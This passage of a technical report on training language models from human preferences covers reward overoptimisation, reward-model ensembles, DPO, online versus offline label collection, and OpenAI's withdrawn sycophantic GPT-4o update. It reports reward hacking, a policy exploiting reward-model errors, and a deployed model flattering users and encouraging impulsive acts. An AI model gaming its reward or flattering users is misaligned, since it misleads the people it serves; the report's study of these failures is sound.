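Removing one bias can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that length balancing and separate length outputs both lower overall accuracy and more than double the failure rate on prompts where people want a longer answer. The paper argues that optimisation then shifts to other shortcuts, most likely agreement and a confident tone. *One Bias After Another* found that a length correction didn't carry over to RewardBench 2, where it raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44.

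To counter the reward model's preference for agreement, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before scoring it. Best-of-N sampling then selected more truthful responses than it did without the request. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from increasing. To use this penalty, the team would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and should penalize it only when the user is wrong.

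After any correction, the team should repeat all the paired tests, not just the one for the feature it corrected.

### What a good score justifies

A reward model that does well on these tests is ready for best-of-N sampling from the starting policy, the use in which benchmark scores best predict performance. Good scores also justify a short trial of policy training. If two reward models score within a couple of points of each other, the team could first compare their scores on each one's weakest category of prompt, which predicted human votes better than average scores did in Frick and colleagues' experiment. It should then train a small policy with each reward model and have people compare the results. About 300 comparisons would measure the win rate to within 6 points.

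Malik and colleagues advise copying the top reward model's recipe with the team's own base model and prompts. A high benchmark score isn't enough reason to download that model and train against it.

Good calibration also doesn't justify trusting every score the policy later reaches. Bai and colleagues treat scores as reliable predictions of human preference only within the range they had tested. If the largest score gap in a team's test pairs is 4 points and the trained policy gains 8, there is no evidence for the predicted win rate of 99.97%.

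## How hard to optimise against the reward model

Choosing responses by their reward-model scores also selects for the reward model's mistakes. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest-scoring responses usually get there for both reasons.

Suppose quality and error are independent, average zero and each have a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of 100 responses scores about 3.5 on average. Only half of that is quality, and the other half is luck. When quality and error both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, Gao and colleagues prove that

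expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

Under this formula, expected quality keeps rising with the score, so harder selection wastes some effort but never does harm. In their experiments, though, quality eventually fell. They think this happened mainly because optimisation reached responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the compared pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where extra length helps.

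One of their prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With 10 candidates, best-of-N sampling picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 candidates it picked a rambling sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes, and the gold model also made a mistake by scoring it 0.55, slightly above the sponge.

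### How the true reward rises and falls

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of every size, all trained on the full set of labels. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 60,000 candidates, and PPO without a KL penalty. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, measured as a gain over the starting policy, followed

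d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

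Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before the reward fell. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but its reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring for a team with a 9-billion-parameter policy, although the comparison covers only two sizes.

They also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for guessing, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above the threshold, more data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b didn't follow a clean formula. The team will have 18,000 comparisons after setting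 aside its test set, well above 2,000. But the threshold is probably higher for human labels, because the gold labels contained no noise.

### A worked example

For best-of-N sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2. The KL divergence there is d² = 4, and solving ln N − (N − 1)/N = 4 gives N ≈ 150.

| Candidates (N) | KL divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
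| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Sixteen candidates already provide 90% of the best possible gain. Beyond 150, the team would pay for more computation and get worse responses, even though the proxy score kept rising. (The last row goes far beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested.)

For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is very sensitive to a and b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence (d²) of 7.4. Lowering b to 0.4 moves it to 20. A KL budget copied from another project could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

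Stopping too early loses much less of the gain than stopping too late. At half the value of d where the gain peaks, which is a quarter of the KL divergence, best-of-N sampling has 75% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning has 85%. At twice that peak value, best-of-N has no gain left and reinforcement learning has 61% of its maximum. These percentages follow from the formulas and are the same for any positive a and b.

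PPO and best-of-N sampling also need separate limits on KL divergence, because PPO uses far more of it for the same improvement. This is partly because some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

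### Setting the KL budget

The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, according to the rule from Aouad and colleagues. In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is roughly ln N − 1, so the number of candidates should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. If 40 candidates work best with a reward model trained on 4,500 comparisons, about 160 should work best with 18,000.

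The rule covers how the budget should change with more data but not where it should start, because nobody can measure how well the comparisons carry over to new prompts. The evidence for the rule is also indirect, because the curves that Aouad and colleagues fitted describe how high the true reward rose, not the KL divergence at which it peaked.

During PPO training, the team controls KL divergence with the penalty β or by stopping early. Gao and colleagues found the two equivalent. Whatever the penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and adding a penalty made that movement level off sooner. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

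A KL penalty may still make training more stable. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with a version that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the starting policy. Ordinary RLHF remained stable, and its KL from the starting policy grew only slowly after an initial rise. In the other version, a 2.8B-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL values where the 1B and 6.9B models did not immediately collapse. This is another reason not to reuse a KL budget from a model of a different size.

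### Finding the peak with human labels

Without a gold model, the team has to ask people whether the policy is still improving. It can save checkpoints at equal intervals of d, use each one to answer new prompts, and have labellers compare the answers. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends adding adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks to human judgements.

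Comparing checkpoints with each other takes fewer labels than comparing each one with the starting policy. Suppose one checkpoint is 1 point better than the starting policy and a later one is 0.75 points better. They would win about 73% and 68% of comparisons against the starting policy, and the team would need roughly 600 labels for each checkpoint to tell those rates apart. If the team compared the two directly, the better checkpoint would win 56% of the time, and about 250 labels would be enough to distinguish that from an even split.

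The peak comes before the later of two checkpoints if the earlier one wins, and after the earlier one if the later one wins. Four rounds of 250 labels would narrow the range considerably and cost $100 to $700 at the prices that Liu and colleagues give. The team doesn't need the exact peak, since the curve is nearly flat there. When two checkpoints are too close to separate, it should keep the earlier one. It should also measure the chosen policy's final win rate on another set of prompts, because picking the winner of several noisy comparisons inflates its measured win rate.

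These labels reveal errors in the reward model's fit, but not the labellers' own errors. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment excludes this problem, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. If training has made wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, human approval could keep rising after the responses have stopped improving. An expert should therefore check a sample from the chosen checkpoint.

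### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one scores too highly will probably not get too high a score from the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five reward models. All five used the same data and pretrained model, and differed only in the last layer's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

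The researchers tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. If the five models score one response at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all score a second at 2.5, averaging ranks the first response higher, at 3.0. The first response's lowest score is 1.9, and subtracting half the variance from its average gives 1.0, so both cautious methods rank the second response higher.

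The experiment used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate human disagreement. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-N sampling from 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Neither cautious method overoptimised, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Part of the improvement probably comes from comparing the methods at a fixed number of candidates, after the single models had passed their peak, so a team that stopped optimising against a single model at its peak would probably gain less from an ensemble.

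With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final reward. Four or five ensemble members were enough, and ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were almost as large as the policy.

These results came from simulated labels with purely random errors, which are the easiest kind for an ensemble to remove. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each language model. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on pairs similar to their training data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time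 about which of 16 candidate responses was best.

An ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than one whose members shared a run. On summaries, with the largest reward models and best-of-N sampling, responses chosen by the ensemble with separate runs beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with a shared run and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons. When a separate language model judged the policies trained with reinforcement learning, it found more overoptimisation. A falling score from a second reward model trained on the same data can therefore warn of overoptimisation, but a rising score doesn't rule it out.

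Eisenstein and colleagues also had to deal with the arbitrary offset in each reward model's scores for a given prompt. If one member of the ensemble scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, its score will always be the lowest. To prevent this, they added a small penalty during training that kept the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

### Errors that every member shares

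Even the ensembles with separate pretraining runs failed when all the members made the same mistake. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree usefully about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same way to responses far from the training data.

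Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared error reduces the value of an ensemble. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent ones would. Four real reward models were worth about 1.5 by this measure, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors that all the members share.

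They also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can detect a shared error. If every member overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists really were 2 points better. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers.

In a test on school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose from 32 answers by a very weak language model. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer to choose from. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average result for a single reward model. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised the figure to 10.8%, but this improvement could be due to chance. The advantage that Coste and colleagues found for such cautious scoring may therefore depend on the kind of error.

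Using reward models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' mistakes were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied language models as judges of preferences, found that errors were about as correlated between providers as within them. Both papers tested general language models, so the results may differ for reward models trained on a team's own comparisons.

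For the running case, an ensemble would mostly reduce random errors from the small, noisy dataset, because its members would all start from the same 9-billion-parameter model. Five full copies would also take a lot of compute to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, such as several output layers on one shared network, or small sets of added weights known as LoRA adapters. In one comparison, the adapters worked better against overoptimisation. The team could get more varied errors by using a different base model, but Malik and colleagues found that PPO did badly when the reward model and the policy had different base models. A reward model built on another base is therefore probably more useful for monitoring training than for supplying the reward.

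### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] as the score of a response and applies the usual logistic loss to the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the policy still improves and then gets worse. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

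As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it, and with IPO its win rate declined little or not at all. When β was low enough to let the policy move far from the reference model, the best checkpoint often came 25% of the way through the first pass over the data. Teams using DPO should therefore save checkpoints well before the first pass ends.

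Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-N sampling, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow any one equation.

Among models of the same size, the usual training statistics (loss and the accuracy of the implied scores) had no clear relationship with win rate, so they couldn't be used to predict its decline. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

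Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, and labellers compare A with B twice and give opposite answers. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and is lowest when the two are equal. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that writes A and B half the time each as for one that writes each 1% of the time and C, which nobody has judged, the other 98%. In a small simulated problem, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses that were not in the data.

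The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. But most of the controlled evidence comes from policies much smaller than today's leading models. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding if a policy became capable enough to deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs was not.

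### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt by 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.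 An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Offline tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the user results. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, so it probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and be willing to block a release over behaviour problems, even when the measured results are good.

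The case shows that a reward learned from real approval can push a widely used model towards behaviour its developer doesn't want, and that a test based on similar approval can miss it. It is much weaker evidence about offline pairwise training. A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to an alternative, and comes from a user who chose to give it rather than a labeller following instructions. OpenAI also changed several things at once, published no test that separated their effects, and called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no measurements of quality during training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether quality peaked and then fell or whether the new mix of rewards favoured flattery from the start. If the mix favoured flattery from the start, stopping earlier would have reduced the flattery, but removing its cause would have required a different reward.

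## Offline against online collection and direct training on the same kind of label

Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that online RLHF can match an offline baseline with a tenth as many comparisons. If the same held for human labellers, 20,000 online comparisons could be as useful as 200,000 offline ones.

Asghari and colleagues trained their Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering subjects such as writing, coding and science. They added a fourth procedure, online training with exploration, to the offline, periodic and online ones.

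| Procedure | Who writes the responses | Which pair the labeller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The latest policy, retrained every 400 batches of 64 prompts | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every batch | Two of 16 responses, chosen at random |
| Online with exploration | The current policy, updated after every batch | The two of 16 responses whose comparison the reward model is least sure about |

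The simulated labeller that chose the winners also compared each trained policy with the starting policy, on 1,000 prompts used for neither training nor tuning. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and online training with exploration did best.

### Finding the most informative pair

A predicted preference of 50% can mean that two responses are equally good, or that the reward model has too little data to tell them apart. A label adds much information only in the second case. To distinguish the two cases, Asghari and colleagues gave the reward model an ensemble of 100 small networks, which all take the output of the same large network as input.

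Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a fixed random network to the output of a network trained on the labels. On familiar pairs, the trained network learns to cancel out the random one, so the members agree. On unfamiliar pairs, the random outputs still differ, so the predictions do too. The whole ensemble increases the parameter count by less than 5%.

Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. The algorithm computes every member's predicted preference for each pair and picks the pair with the largest variance. Suppose four members all predict 50% for one pair, and predict 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% for another. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the algorithm sends the second pair to the labeller.

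One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Coste and colleagues used ensembles in the opposite way, to steer the policy away from uncertain responses.

### A small push that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues could avoid this by going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse policies. Their solution was to add a small positive number, ε, to the signal that tells the policy how much to reinforce response Y when it competes with Y′:

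signal = P(Y over Y′) − 1/2 + ε.

If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning, the signals without ε are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With ε at 0.02 (a made-up value), they become +0.22 and −0.18. They now add up to slightly more than zero, which favours text the policy already writes. This probably helps because lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't control where that probability goes, and some of it may go to worse text.

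### Ten times measured, a thousand times projected

The measured result is that online training with exploration, using fewer than 20,000 comparisons, matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones. For this they fitted the following curve to each method's win rate after n comparisons:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b).

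The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and it approaches 100% as n grows. Each tenfold increase in n divides the gap to 100% by 10^b.

Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline comparisons needed grows as the number of online ones raised to the power b(online)/b(offline). The paper's text doesn't give the fitted values, but the two headline figures imply a ratio of about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the measured tenfold gain, a million online comparisons would match about 230 million offline ones if the ratio were 1.8, and 3.5 billion if it were 2.5.

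The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset tested and assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If online training levelled off below a 100% win rate, the projected gain would be too high. It could also be too low, because the √(log M) formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that offline training improves more slowly than this curve at very large dataset sizes.

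### How far the tenfold gain can be trusted

The runs differed in how they trained the policy as well as in how they collected labels. In offline policy training, each prompt supplied one random pair of responses per update. The online policy also learned from the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by the reward model, and benefited from ε. According to the published description, the online method generated 2,048 responses per batch, against 256 for the offline method, counting those written for labelling. Some of the gain may therefore come from better policy training, which an offline team could copy without buying labels.

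The researchers tuned each procedure separately, including the offline baseline, but the baseline's comparisons were all random pairs from the starting policy. They didn't test an offline dataset with better-chosen pairs, such as one that includes some high-scoring responses.

The simulated labeller is another reason for caution. It followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and it both supplied the labels and judged the results. If a policy learned to exploit one of its quirks, the win rate would rise as if the policy had improved. Asghari and colleagues also say they didn't aim to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and they don't state how many random seeds they used. The study is good evidence that offline collection wastes labels, but the factor of ten may not hold with human labellers.

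Online collection is also harder to organise, because labellers would have to finish each of the team's 312 or so batches before the next could begin. This would take 39 eight-hour days at an hour per batch, or more than a year at one batch per working day.

### Other tests of active selection

Active selection means choosing which pairs to label based on what the model has learned so far. Asghari and colleagues put its gains in earlier work at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. One of those studies, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), used uncertainty to help choose pairs that improved the reward model, but kept the language model fixed.

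*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) draws one reward function at random from those that fit the data and picks the response which that function scores highest. When the aim is to learn as much as possible from paid labellers, it compares this response with the one whose predicted preference against it varies most. This method is close to the DeepMind rule but fixes one response before choosing the other.

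*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with an online form of direct preference optimisation, using labels from AI judges. Active selection didn't produce consistently higher win rates than random selection, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. It did seem to prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.9 across runs) but hardly changed under active selection.

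This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because the selection rules are nearly opposite. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the policy. A large gap means the policy already ranks one response well above the other. The DeepMind rule selects pairs on which the ensemble members' predictions differ.

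In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that standard criteria for designing experiments don't suit preference data. Their own methods needed fewer labels on real and synthetic datasets. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a model against opponents that expose poorly covered responses. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method beat standard ones that used the same amount of computation.

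### When online learning needs deliberate exploration

Many theoretical methods explore through optimism, giving extra credit to responses that might turn out to be very good. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* how this can fail with preferences. Suppose response A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and the algorithm measures every response against A. Nobody has compared B or C with A, so both look promising, and the policy generates them often. But the algorithm draws both responses in a pair from that policy, so labellers keep comparing B with C, which never reveals that A is better.

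The policy in this example has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point short of the best one for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the algorithm allows for. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 comparisons, over half the team's budget. Always comparing new responses with the starting policy's can also fail, because an improved policy wins nearly every time and the labels provide little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. For a single prompt with a limited set of responses, they prove that the total shortfall then no longer grows exponentially with r_max/β.

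The DeepMind rule avoids repeating comparisons whose outcome is already clear. But it selects only from 16 responses from the current policy, so it can't find a good response that the policy never generates.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for plain online RLHF. It proves that, under its assumptions, the total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, even without deliberate exploration. One reason is that the KL penalty stops the probability of any response from falling too far. But the limit can be enormous. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the proof guarantees only that no response becomes more than 485 million times less likely than it was at the start.

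Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why simply sampling from the current policy helps. Each update moves the policy closer to the target, so its next responses cover the target better and their labels are more informative. With large enough batches, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. A method that uses only the starting policy's responses has a worst-case error of at least about √(C/n), where C measures how poorly those responses cover the target. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple class of policies.

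Kim and colleagues also designed a way of choosing pairs that in theory needs only two rounds, which are much easier to schedule than 312 batches. This suggests the team could compromise by collecting half its labels offline, training a policy, and collecting the rest on that policy's responses.

### How direct preference optimisation works

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without generating new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives its loss from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

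r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

The term β ln Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the rest into the usual logistic loss gives

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(winner | x) / π₀(winner | x)] − β ln [π(loser | x) / π₀(loser | x)]).

Suppose β is 0.1 and people choose response A over response B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. To match this, training has to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(10), or about 22,000.

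*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. DPO therefore has the same problems as an ordinary reward model when preferences form cycles or labellers want different things.

DPO and RLHF can lead to different results in practice, though they would lead to the same result with unlimited data that covers every response and a policy flexible enough to fit it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the DPO loss drops a constraint and so has more solutions than RLHF does. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which the best policy for RLHF doesn't minimise the DPO loss.

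Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that either RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on what the reward model and the policy can represent. They also construct a case where the true reward is sparse, meaning that few features matter, and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

### The same labels with and without a reward model

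*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods that use the same fixed set of preference labels. The method it calls "online" fits a preference model to the labels, then uses that model to judge new responses from the policy during training. This report counts that as offline RLHF because nobody collects new labels. The method it calls "offline" trains the policy directly on the labels. Both use the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error.

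The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label four public datasets and judge the results. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters. Training with a preference model reached a higher peak win rate than direct training on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Unequal tuning doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for direct training and only one for the method with a preference model. They didn't equalise computation between the two methods.

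Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. They saved every response and label from a run with the preference model, shuffled them, and trained another policy directly on the result. This gave direct training the same coverage, but it helped substantially only on the Chatbot Arena dataset. Training directly on pairs of excellent responses from an already trained policy barely improved on the starting policy. Direct training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly.

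They also found that ranking responses well and writing good ones are different skills. Directly trained policies picked the winner in 60% to 70% of the original pairs. Policies trained with the preference model did no better than chance on those pairs, yet wrote better responses. Direct training often lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, but lowered the loser's more.

Other comparisons are less clear, partly because PPO is hard to tune. In the original DPO paper, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, although the two policies sampled at different temperatures. For dialogue, the researchers used a public PPO model that they couldn't get to beat its base model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project to train open language models, found that PPO with little tuning did slightly worse than DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two computing nodes and DPO about 4 hours on one,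 so PPO used about fourteen times as many node-hours.

*D2PO* (2024) helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm. The researchers fitted a reward model to 50,000 comparisons, used it to label new responses from the policy, and trained on those labels with the DPO loss. This did better than standard DPO in every setting they tried, while PPO with a fixed reward model did worse than standard DPO in two of four settings. A reward model seems useful even when PPO isn't, so a team that has trouble with PPO could try DPO on reward-model labels before dropping its reward model.

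### Why the implicit reward model is less accurate

Any policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model, because the DPO loss uses the policy to score each response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters were consistently less accurate than explicit ones.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss, and three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy on new pairs after training on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, or RewardMATH, a maths dataset.

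| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. The implicit model's score depends on the probability of each exact token. Raising the probability of "great" at some point in a sentence can lower that of "excellent", since only one word can fill that position. In a simple test with statements of agreement and disagreement, both models were 100% accurate on the original wording, but on paraphrases the explicit model stayed at 100%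 while the implicit model fell to about 2%.

Another possible explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with puzzles where the solution is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but couldn't produce any valid routes, so learning to recognise them hadn't required learning to produce them.

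Explicit models aren't always better. The implicit models trained on chat scored 10 points higher on maths and code, and the researchers can't fully explain why. Tang and colleagues found that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. The results still favour an explicit reward model for the team, because the team's policy will mostly produce new wordings of familiar kinds of answer.

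### Rules for a fair baseline

These comparisons suggest what a team should do before claiming that a new method beats offline RLHF, or that it doesn't.

- Give each method the same number of labels, and count the ones used to choose a checkpoint. At 200,000 comparisons, the DeepMind offline baseline had about 20 saved versions to test on 1,000 prompts each. With human judges, that would take about 20,000 extra comparisons, as many as the team's whole budget.
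- Spend the same effort on tuning each method, or report the difference. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* discloses that its researchers spent more than 2,000 GPU-hours tuning the data and settings for a Bradley-Terry model, then reused most of them for the new preference model.
- Use the same policy training where possible. If the online method learns from the best and worst of 16 responses, the offline baseline should too.
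- State the computation for each method, including the number of responses it generates. DPO may be the better choice for a team with little computing power even if it produces a slightly worse policy.
- Choose checkpoints and settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, as Asghari and colleagues did.
- Repeat each run with several random seeds. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per method can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 4.5 points.
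- Use a judge that didn't supply the training labels, and test general abilities as well. Some of the policies that Oh and colleagues trained with a weak judge won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

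## Asking for something other than pairwise choices

Two methods are harder to compare fairly when they use different kinds of label, because 20,000 ratings take a different amount of work from 20,000 comparisons and carry a different amount of information.

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and the labeller has to read only one response. Errors reduce both figures. A labeller who picks the better response 84% of the time provides 0.37 bits per choice. If all five levels are equally common, a labeller who gives the right rating 60% of the time and is otherwise one point off provides 1.1 bits per rating. But if the labeller is right half the time and the errors fall evenly on the other four levels, a rating provides only 0.32 bits, less than the choice.

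A rating also describes how good a single response is, while policy training depends on which of several responses to the same prompt is better. If a strict rater gives a good response a 3 and a lenient rater gives a worse one a 4, the ratings put them in the wrong order. One person choosing between the two would apply the same standard to both.

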